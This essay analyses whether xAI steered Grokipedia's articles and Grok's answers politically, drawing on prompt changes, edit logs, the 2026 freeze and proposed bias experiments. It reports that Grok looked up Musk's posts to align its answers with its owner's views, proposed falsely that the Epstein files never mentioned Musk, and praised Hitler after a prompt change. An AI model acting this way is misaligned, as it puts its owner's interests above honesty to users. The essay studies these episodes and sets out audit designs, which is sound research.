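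Musk's promise to remove propaganda is good evidence against a purely accidental slant, because an owner with no interest in Wikipedia's politics would be unlikely to make it. It does little to show whether he wanted a fair encyclopedia or one that spread his opinions, because most people think their own opinions are fair, so he could have made the promise sincerely in either case. He also had a reason to exaggerate how different the encyclopedia would be, since he was advertising it to people who distrust Wikipedia.

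### Changes to the chatbot's instructions

The evidence about the Grok chatbot is more direct. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without approval. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

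On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

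Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the country. Five months later, The Atlantic found that Grokipedia treated the same conspiracy theory as fact. But Trump was also promoting the theory that May, so the subject was not specific to Musk.

Outsiders cannot check xAI's explanations, and the company has an obvious reason to blame an employee. Even if the explanations are true, Grokipedia could be slanted in its owner's favor without any order from him. An employee might change a prompt because he guesses that the owner would like the result. Investigators could then search every message the owner sent and find no instruction to make the change.

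xAI began publishing the chatbot's prompts after the May incident, which let outsiders follow later changes. In early July it added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and another telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the line about political incorrectness.

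The New York Times tested Grok before and after these updates and published the results in September 2025. It asked the May version and several July versions 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

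These totals, 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left, are weaker evidence of a general move to the right than they may seem. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, at least 21 of the 35 would move right about 16% of the time. The moves to the left also suggest that an owner who changes a model's instructions can't be sure of getting the results he wants.

A change to a single answer is more revealing. On 10 July, a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk publicly apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's best-known concerns. CJR summarizes the newspaper's analysis as showing that Musk manipulated Grok's responses case by case.

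The Times did not compare Grok with other companies' models over the same weeks, as a difference-in-differences study would. Such a comparison was less necessary than in a study of a newspaper's sale, because the Times asked each version the same questions and xAI had published many of the changes it made between versions. But further training could also have changed some answers, so the new instructions may not explain every difference.

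Another episode that July seems to have happened without any instruction. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. He thought the behavior was probably unintended. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk thought to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

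### Why evidence about the chatbot may not apply to the encyclopedia

xAI can give the chatbot and the encyclopedia different instructions. The May change shows how separate such instructions can be, since by xAI's account it affected only the bot that replies to posts on X. These episodes also happened at least three months before Grokipedia opened, and xAI said it had reversed or corrected most of them.

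xAI does not appear to have published the instructions for writing Grokipedia articles. According to CJR, many of Grok's processes remain "largely invisible", although Musk has said they should be open-source. xAI has been little help to reporters who ask, and several outlets received an automatic reply that said "Legacy Media Lies".

Part of Grok's instructions may have slipped into the articles by accident. 404 Media found pages containing stray text such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which looks like Grok restating a rule. Such a rule would explain why Triedman and Mantzarlis found almost no citations of Wikimedia sites. A researcher could search saved copies of the articles for other leaked phrases, using words such as "instructions" or "must not cite". Even one clear example about politics would be direct evidence of political instructions, which no comparison of averages can provide.

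Some of the chatbot evidence is more likely than the rest to apply to Grokipedia. A line in the X bot's prompt affects only that bot. Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions seems to have come from the model's information about who made it, so it could appear in any product where Grok has that information and can search X. But Grokipedia's launch version seldom cited Musk's account, which suggests that Grok rarely relied on his posts when writing, unless it used them without citing them.

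The July line about media bias is harder to judge. If xAI gave Grok a similar line for the encyclopedia, some articles would probably dismiss press criticism as biased, and reporters found several that do. But a model could also have learned to write that way from conservative websites. If xAI published the encyclopedia's instructions, readers could see whether they included such a line.

The chatbot episodes show that Musk watches Grok's political answers, that he is willing to have one changed because he disagrees with it, and that xAI can do this overnight. They make it more likely that someone at xAI did the same to Grokipedia, but they cannot show which articles were changed.

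### Who proposes edits, and what Grok accepts

The public record of Grokipedia's edits starts on the day it launched. Hadad and colleagues downloaded the suggestions made up to 24 November 2025, which came from 4,506 people and concerned 4,730 pages. Each record includes the proposed change and Grok's written feedback. The data have a gap between 4 and 13 November, with only 104 suggestions. The researchers think xAI may have temporarily restricted the suggestion form to some users, or the system may have recorded those suggestions later.

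Contributors to Grokipedia focused on different topics from Wikipedia's editors. Among 845 pages that received at least two edits on both sites, the pages that drew the largest shares of editors on Wikipedia were mostly about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died. On Grokipedia, they were about subjects of lasting controversy, including Hitler, Vladimir Putin, Covid-19 and climate change. People with strong opinions may therefore have influenced Grokipedia's suggestions more than Wikipedia's edits during the weeks studied. Hadad and colleagues did not examine the political aims of the suggestions.

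DiResta and Robertson counted 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and attribute 57.8% of them to two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor". The Tow Center's figure is higher, at more than three quarters, because DiResta and Robertson studied a longer period that includes the early weeks, when people made most of the suggestions, and the months after April, when people made all of them.

On 31 January 2026, the day after the US government released another batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to the entry on Musk, its owner, that the files had never mentioned him. CJR notes that the new batch mentioned him several times, but does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion.

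One would expect a steered model to make a false statement in its owner's favor. But Grok's suggestions seem to draw on trending topics on X, where Musk has many defenders, so it may have repeated what they were posting. A researcher could check what Grok proposed that week for other prominent people in the files. If its suggestions also cleared them, a general tendency to repeat popular denials would be a better explanation than steering.

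Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence about politics. DiResta and Robertson found that 97% of suggestions carried the tag "UPDATE_INFORMATION", and that before the freeze Grok approved or carried out 76.5% of these. They call these suggestions factual corrections, but the tag describes only the kind of change, and an update can be political, such as one that adds a recent scandal to a senator's article.

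A better test would separate suggestions that make a politician look worse from those that make the politician look better, then compare acceptance rates between parties. If Grok accepted 75% of unflattering suggestions about Republicans and 65% of those about Democrats, a researcher would need about 330 such suggestions for each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the logs probably contain that many. Raters would also have to judge how true and well sourced each suggestion was, because one party's critics may have sent in worse ones.

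Grok's written reasons for rejecting edits would also help, since they are the closest thing to published rules. When it rejected the story about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Fox News host, it objected to "transient social media engagement". The Chenab Times reported that it rejected a fix for duplicated articles because the scope was "too broad". A researcher could collect all the rejections made for the same stated reason and check whether Grok had accepted similar material about the other party.

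### The March rewrite, the freeze and the restart

The edit records became much less reliable on 14 March 2026, when xAI seems to have had the encyclopedia rewritten. DiResta and Robertson noticed this by comparing the site's logs with the Tow Center's earlier copies. Each suggestion is linked to a passage that the contributor highlighted. The rewrite changed many of those passages, and when the software could no longer find them, it relabeled accepted suggestions as rejected with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's copy shows that Grok approved ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in launch week. The site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the requested changes.

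This looks like a software fault, but it could produce false evidence of political bias. Suppose Grok accepted 70% of suggestions on both Democrats' and Republicans' pages, and the rewrite then broke half of the accepted suggestions for Democrats and a fifth for Republicans. The site would show acceptance rates of 35% and 56%, though Grok had treated the parties equally. Anyone studying acceptance rates before March should use the Tow Center's copies.

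The rewrite also shows that xAI can change articles without using the suggestion system. It could change a single article this way, and a reader who checked only the list of suggestions might never find out. Saved copies of the text are the best way to detect such changes.

The tilt that Koch and Posztos measured in politicians' biographies remained after the rewrite. That makes a lasting cause, such as the model's training, its sources or a standing instruction, more likely than manual changes made before the launch, but it doesn't help distinguish between those three.

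A few weeks later Grokipedia stopped changing. DiResta had noticed suggestions waiting more than six weeks for a decision, and she and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. They tested this by suggesting an indisputable fact, the SpaceX IPO, and got no answer.

They then looked for recent decisions on suggested edits to the most popular pages. Grokipedia has no public ranking, so they typed the 10,000 most common words from its article titles into the search box, which suggests the most-viewed matching pages, and collected more than 300,000 pages. On the ChatGPT entry, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and decided none since. Decisions had also stopped on major political pages for both parties and on the page of a second-division football club, a pattern that a political block would not explain.

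Parts of the system had stopped earlier. The public feed of edits worked on 12 January but returned an error by 5 March. Grok stopped carrying out readers' approved suggestions around 22 March. It stopped making its own suggestions in stages between March and mid-April. Someone may have been winding the project down, or its parts may have failed one after another. One frequent contributor wrote on X that a person he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. Musk had not posted about Grokipedia since February.

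DiResta and Robertson's own figures raise some doubt about their argument that Grok was keeping up with suggestions until the freeze. People sent in an average of 216 suggestions a week after April, or a little over 3,000 by 5 August, when the two published their findings. If that average covers the same pages as the 13,002 unanswered suggestions, Grok must have left nearly 10,000 undecided before the freeze. It could decide most suggestions within minutes and still leave thousands unanswered. The subjects of those unanswered suggestions would be worth checking.

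Editing resumed in September 2026. IT之家 reports that the new live page shows a larger number of recent changes at once than the old one, and that the home page lists the latest edits. This restores some of the view of edits that outsiders lost early in the year. Earlier log entries have changed, so it would be safer for researchers to save the feed as it appears.

### Contesting a sentence on Grokipedia and on Wikipedia

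DiResta reported that the Grokipedia article about her repeated a conspiracy theory that her former Stanford research team censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The table compares how the subject of an article could contest such a claim on each site.

| Stage | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the objection | Highlight the sentence and fill in a form | Ask for a change on the talk page, since she is the subject |
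| Who decides | Grok | Any editor at first, then those who join the discussion |
| Stated rule | No published criteria | Published policies on neutrality, sources and living people |
| Reasons | Grok's written feedback | Edit summaries and signed comments |
| Appeal | Apparently none, except to submit again | Noticeboards, a request for comment and a challenge to its result |
| Record | A log of suggestions, whose labels can change | Every version of the article, with account names and times |

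Grokipedia's form for suggesting edits is easy to use. According to techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a copy of a December 2025 report by The Verge, contributors summarize their change and can add new wording and sources. But the site gave no instructions on what makes a good suggestion. Gildersleve describes Grok's criteria for accepting changes as opaque. In November 2025, PolitiFact could not tell whether Grok or a person corrected errors.

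Contributors therefore have to work out what will get the model to accept a change. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes an experienced Wikipedia editor, known as Belmont, who had submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia out of curiosity. After Savage wrote a blog post about errors in a Grokipedia article, Belmont asked Grok to read the post, confirm that the post was right and make any necessary corrections. This left Grok to judge the evidence, decide the dispute and rewrite the text without input from anyone else.

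On Wikipedia, any editor could immediately remove the sentence about DiResta if it lacked a citation, because it is a contentious claim about a living person. If it cited a weak source, editors could dispute the source publicly. This does not guarantee a good result, since many requests for comment lapse without a decision and a subject without allies may wait a long time for help. Grokipedia's system, when it is working, usually decides within minutes, which is an advantage for someone with a simple error in their biography.

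A fast review is less useful if the error comes from an instruction, such as one to treat misinformation research as censorship. Grok would follow the same instruction when it judged DiResta's correction, and its feedback could cite a lack of reliable sources without mentioning the instruction. A biased Wikipedia editor could also give a misleading reason, but other editors could overrule him, and his name would appear beside the edit.

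Grokipedia's form makes it easier to run a test like Kalla and Aronow's experiment on senators' Wikipedia articles. A researcher could submit true, well-sourced suggestions about politicians of both parties and about Musk and his rivals, choosing at random whether each is flattering or unflattering. If Grok accepted unflattering facts about Sam Altman much more often than equally well-sourced ones about Musk, random assignment would make it hard to attribute the difference to the quality of the suggestions. The researcher would still need to see Grok's instructions, or hear from someone who wrote them, to learn whether anyone had asked Grok to treat the two men differently.

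## Experiments on the models that write the articles

Researchers can approximate the counterfactual baseline, the article as it would have read without the owner's intervention, by having the language model write the article again under different conditions. They cannot repeat a newsroom's past coverage in this way.

The most useful comparisons would be to have Grok write without xAI's instructions, which would show how much those instructions affect what it writes, and to have another company's model write from the same sources, which would show whether Grok is unusual. Koch and Posztos say they cannot tell whether other models would write politicians' biographies the way Grok does.

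### Varying the model, the instructions and the sources

A good experiment would change the model, its instructions and its permitted sources separately. Suppose a researcher picks 100 subjects in advance and has both Grok and another company's model write about each one. Each model writes under xAI's instructions and under a plain request for a neutral encyclopedia article, in each case once with the sources xAI permits and once with a wider set. Raters who don't know which combination produced an article then score its slant. The table gives invented average scores, where higher numbers mean a more right-wing slant.

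| Model and instructions | Wider set of sources | xAI's permitted sources |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, plain request | 2 | 6 |
| Grok, xAI's instructions | 10 | 18 |
| Other model, plain request | 0 | 4 |
| Other model, xAI's instructions | 4 | 8 |

The researcher estimates the effect of the instructions by averaging the differences in the four comparisons where only the instructions change. Those differences are 8, 12, 4 and 4, which average 7. The same calculation gives 5 for the sources (4, 8, 4 and 4) and 5 for the model (2, 2, 6 and 10).

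xAI's instructions move Grok by 10 points on average and the other model by only 4, so a researcher who tested them on the other model alone would underestimate their effect on Grokipedia. The most relevant comparison is between Grok with xAI's instructions and sources, at 18, and Grok with a plain request and the wider sources, at 2. Together, xAI's instructions and sources add 16 points. Those points can't be divided between the two in a single correct way, because the instructions add 8 points with the wider sources and 12 with xAI's.

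The last 2 points could still come from steering, because Grok's fine-tuning is the same in every row and a request for neutrality may not undo its effects. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models favored particular countries' accounts of historical events, and that simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

The researcher also needs repeated runs, because a model rarely writes the same article twice. Suppose the score for one subject varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10. With five runs under each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(10²/5 + 10²/5), or about 6.3, so a 12-point effect on that article would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 20 runs under each condition, the standard error falls to 3.2 and the effect would be clear. Five runs are plenty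 for an average over 100 subjects, but detecting steering in only a few articles would take more.

### Articles that other models wrote in the open

No one appears to have run this experiment on Grokipedia. In the closest project, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), three models wrote about 1.3 million articles for an open encyclopedia. Starting from a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, the model wrote an article with links, then an article on each linked subject that passed a set of filters, and so on. The models could not look anything up, so everything came from their training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of the articles, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Saeed and Razniewski published every prompt and article, whereas xAI has disclosed no methodology for Grokipedia, according to the follow-up paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026).

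Among the first 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three collections. The models had the same starting point and no owner with a political aim, yet their encyclopedias covered largely different subjects. A subject's absence from an AI-written encyclopedia is therefore weak evidence that somebody removed it.

Saeed and Razniewski also generated articles on 1,000 subjects that Grokipedia covers, choosing those with the most edits on Wikipedia. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims and contradicted 0.8%. For Grokipedia, the figures were 79.1% and 1.8%. Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, so its claims may have been more obscure and harder to confirm.

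These 1,000 pairs could also serve as a rough political baseline. A researcher could score both versions for slant and see whether Grokipedia is to the right of another model's articles as well as Wikipedia's. Saeed and Razniewski did not do this, and they stress that they measured factual support, not neutrality or omission. The comparison would be imperfect because LLMpedia's models wrote from memory, while Grok cites sources.

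Some of Grokipedia's framing could be typical of language models in general. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 systems that summarize news and found that several large language models framed events more often than human writers did. If encyclopedia articles by other models are also more heavily framed than Wikipedia's, the amount of framing on Grokipedia would not be evidence that xAI steered it, though the direction of the framing still might be.

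### What it means for a model to reflect its creators

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages per model (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how favorably the writer seemed to view the person, on a five-point scale. Describing political figures is closer to writing an encyclopedia than answering a political quiz is. One weakness is that a model biased toward someone may rate its own praise of them as neutral.

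American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Among the American models, Google's Gemini and an early version of Grok differed most. Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with progressive values, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

That difference is weak evidence of Musk's influence, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok and Musk controls neither company. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. A model can reflect its creators' views because they trained it on text in their own language, because the people who graded its answers shared their outlook, or because someone ordered it.

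Training data can produce a slant that nobody at the company wants. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. They also found that 1.64% of documents in a large public collection of Chinese training text shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

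To test whether such text can change a model, they further trained Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state-controlled news had weaker effects. Because the researchers changed only the documents, this is much better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models.

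In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that open training datasets contained more left-leaning than right-leaning material. The political positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions, in most cases even before fine-tuning.

Other evidence points to fine-tuning, over which a company has more control. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after fine-tuning. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Fine-tuning moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it. Alibaba's Qwen went from no clear preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

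Six matches out of seven is weak evidence, since a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gave a clearer result (p = 0.032), but much of it came from Qwen. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the original models may have had preferences that their questions did not reveal. That could explain the apparent conflict with the findings of Ceron and colleagues, who also studied different political questions.

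Haller, Vamvas and colleagues found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can even reverse the direction of its bias. Comparing Grok before and after xAI's fine-tuning in the same way would show whether the fine-tuning moved it to the right, but not whether anyone intended that.

### Grok's politics outside the encyclopedia

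If Grok leans right in everything it writes, xAI would not have needed special instructions to make the encyclopedia lean right too. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models political questions for The Washington Post. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. He asked each question five times to check that the answers were consistent. The table shows the results as reported in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

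| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The evidence is thin for the Post's conclusion that even Grok leaned left on average. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would mean that Grok gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones. If each of those 22 answers were equally likely to lean either way, at least 12 would lean left about 42% of the time. The evidence that Grok is to the right of the other models is much stronger, since none of them gave more than two answers with only right-leaning arguments.

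A test by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, seems to contradict the Post. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from Grok mostly favored the right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left. The two tests used different questions, but both put Grok to the right of its main competitors. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

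The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* cites Grok's exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's, as evidence that someone deliberately intervened on at least some topics. Many conservatives hold the same position, so one answer is weak evidence of an intervention.

These results make Grok's general politics a plausible cause of Grokipedia's lean. They don't show how large that effect is, because a model limited to 30 words has to leave out arguments it could include in a long article. Anthropic made a similar objection to the Post's test.

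### Whether Grok writes in the voice of a politician's supporters

Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok writes about politicians as their supporters would, citing earlier research that used language models to simulate groups of people. If they are right, biographies of Democrats should have gained mostly liberal-sounding text, but they gained just as much conservative-sounding text. Conservative-sounding text increased about 7 times as much as it did on average across all 98,013 biographies, and liberal-sounding text about 10 times as much. Grok clearly made these articles more political, but not in the way a supporter would. Writing as each politician's supporters would should also produce favorable articles about politicians from all parties, but *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that Grokipedia was less favorable to those from socially liberal parties.

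Individual articles support the same conclusion. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's introduction to the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Few of her supporters would have put that in the introduction. But Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at articles that differed greatly from Wikipedia's, so hers may not be typical. Overall, the suggestion explains the Republican biographies better than the Democratic ones.

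Models may also adapt to the person they are talking to. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, describes a study that calls them "ideological chameleons" and warns of personalized echo chambers. An encyclopedia article isn't written for a particular user, so Grok would have to adapt to the subject or the sources instead.

A researcher could test this by preparing a folder of sources on each of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans. One version of the folder would include the politician's own website and supporters' pages, and the other would leave them out. If several companies' models wrote flattering articles about both parties' politicians with the first version but not the second, imitation of the sources would be the likely cause. If only Grok wrote less favorably about Democrats than Republicans from equivalent folders, the cause would have to be in Grok or its instructions.

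### Planting a known slant

Deliberately slanted articles would be a closer control for Grokipedia than Ruwiki is. Researchers would have a model write some articles with neutral instructions and others with instructions to favor one side, then run the method on the mixed set without revealing which are which. Slanted articles that the method flags would count as hits, and any neutral ones it flags as false alarms.

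Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, ran a similar experiment in which nine models summarized 1,000 news articles under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each summary from its text alone. The table shows how often the label matched the instruction for the five commercial models.

| Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Centrist |
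|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% | 95.2% |

Gemini wrongly labeled only 3% to 8% of the centrist summaries as slanted. It labeled most of the slanted summaries it missed as centrist, but a miss can mean either that Gemini overlooked the slant or that the model that wrote the summary had barely slanted it. Grok's high scores suggest that it follows political instructions more fully than its competitors do. An instruction from its owner would therefore probably affect Grok more, though this doesn't show that xAI gave one.

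Slant that a model writes on request is also unusually easy to spot. When the nine models labeled 12,000 ordinary news articles as left, center or right, the best of them matched the existing labels only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A test that uses deliberately slanted articles should therefore include some with weak slant, such as those written after adding a single line to the model's instructions.

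Saeed and Razniewski deliberately varied the slant of encyclopedia articles by telling each of their three models to write as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author or a conservative one. The articles covered ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. A program then counted words from 24 lists. Of 648 comparisons between personas, 37 showed a significant difference in an expected direction. The researchers used a significance threshold 648 times as strict as the usual 5%, so chance alone would rarely produce even one such difference, compared with about 32 at the usual threshold.

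On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning author used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words or word parts than the conservative one. Political differences disappeared on Babylon, an uncontroversial subject. Two other uncontroversial subjects, quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*, together produced only six significant differences. The accuracy of the claims varied by at most 3.6 percentage points between authors, so fact-checking alone would have missed the slant.

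The experiment shows that word counts can detect a planted slant across groups of articles. It did not measure how often the method would flag a neutral article, because the program compared groups instead of classifying single articles. The researchers also knew the topics when they chose the word lists.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), a study of how well people spot biased words, used a score that would suit planted tests:

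d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In an invented example, one method flags 70% of slanted articles and 20% of neutral ones, which gives d′ = 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36. Another flags 90% and 46%, which gives 1.28 + 0.10 = 1.38. The two methods are about equally good at telling slanted articles from neutral ones. The second finds more of the slanted articles only because it flags articles of both kinds more readily.

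False alarms matter most when steering is rare. If 20 of 1,000 articles are steered, the method with the 70% hit rate would find 14 of them but also flag 196 of the other 980. Only about 7% of the flagged articles would be steered, so someone would have to check each one by hand.

No one appears to have given the main Grokipedia methods a blind test of this kind. Saeed and Razniewski's topic collection would be a good place to start, since it contains about 27,000 articles with known instructions. Researchers could test Koch and Posztos's classifier and the LLM judges from *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* on these articles without generating any new text.

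### What outsiders can test without xAI

Outsiders can already do much of this work by sending their own instructions and sources to Grok and its competitors through the companies' paid developer interfaces. They could also add the line about media bias from Grok's published July 2025 prompt to a plain request for an encyclopedia article and measure how much the article changes. That would not show whether xAI used such a line for Grokipedia.

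Outside researchers cannot reproduce Grokipedia without its actual instructions, its source rules and the exact version of Grok that wrote the articles. If their version of an article differs from the published one, a mismatch in any of these could be the cause. Only xAI can supply this material, along with a copy of that version of Grok from before its fine-tuning.

xAI could let an independent auditor run its system without publishing the instructions. The auditor would choose the subjects, generate each article many times with the current instructions, and then repeat the process with one political instruction or source rule removed. The auditor should first check that the system produces articles like those on the site. Otherwise, xAI could hand over a harmless set of instructions that it never used.
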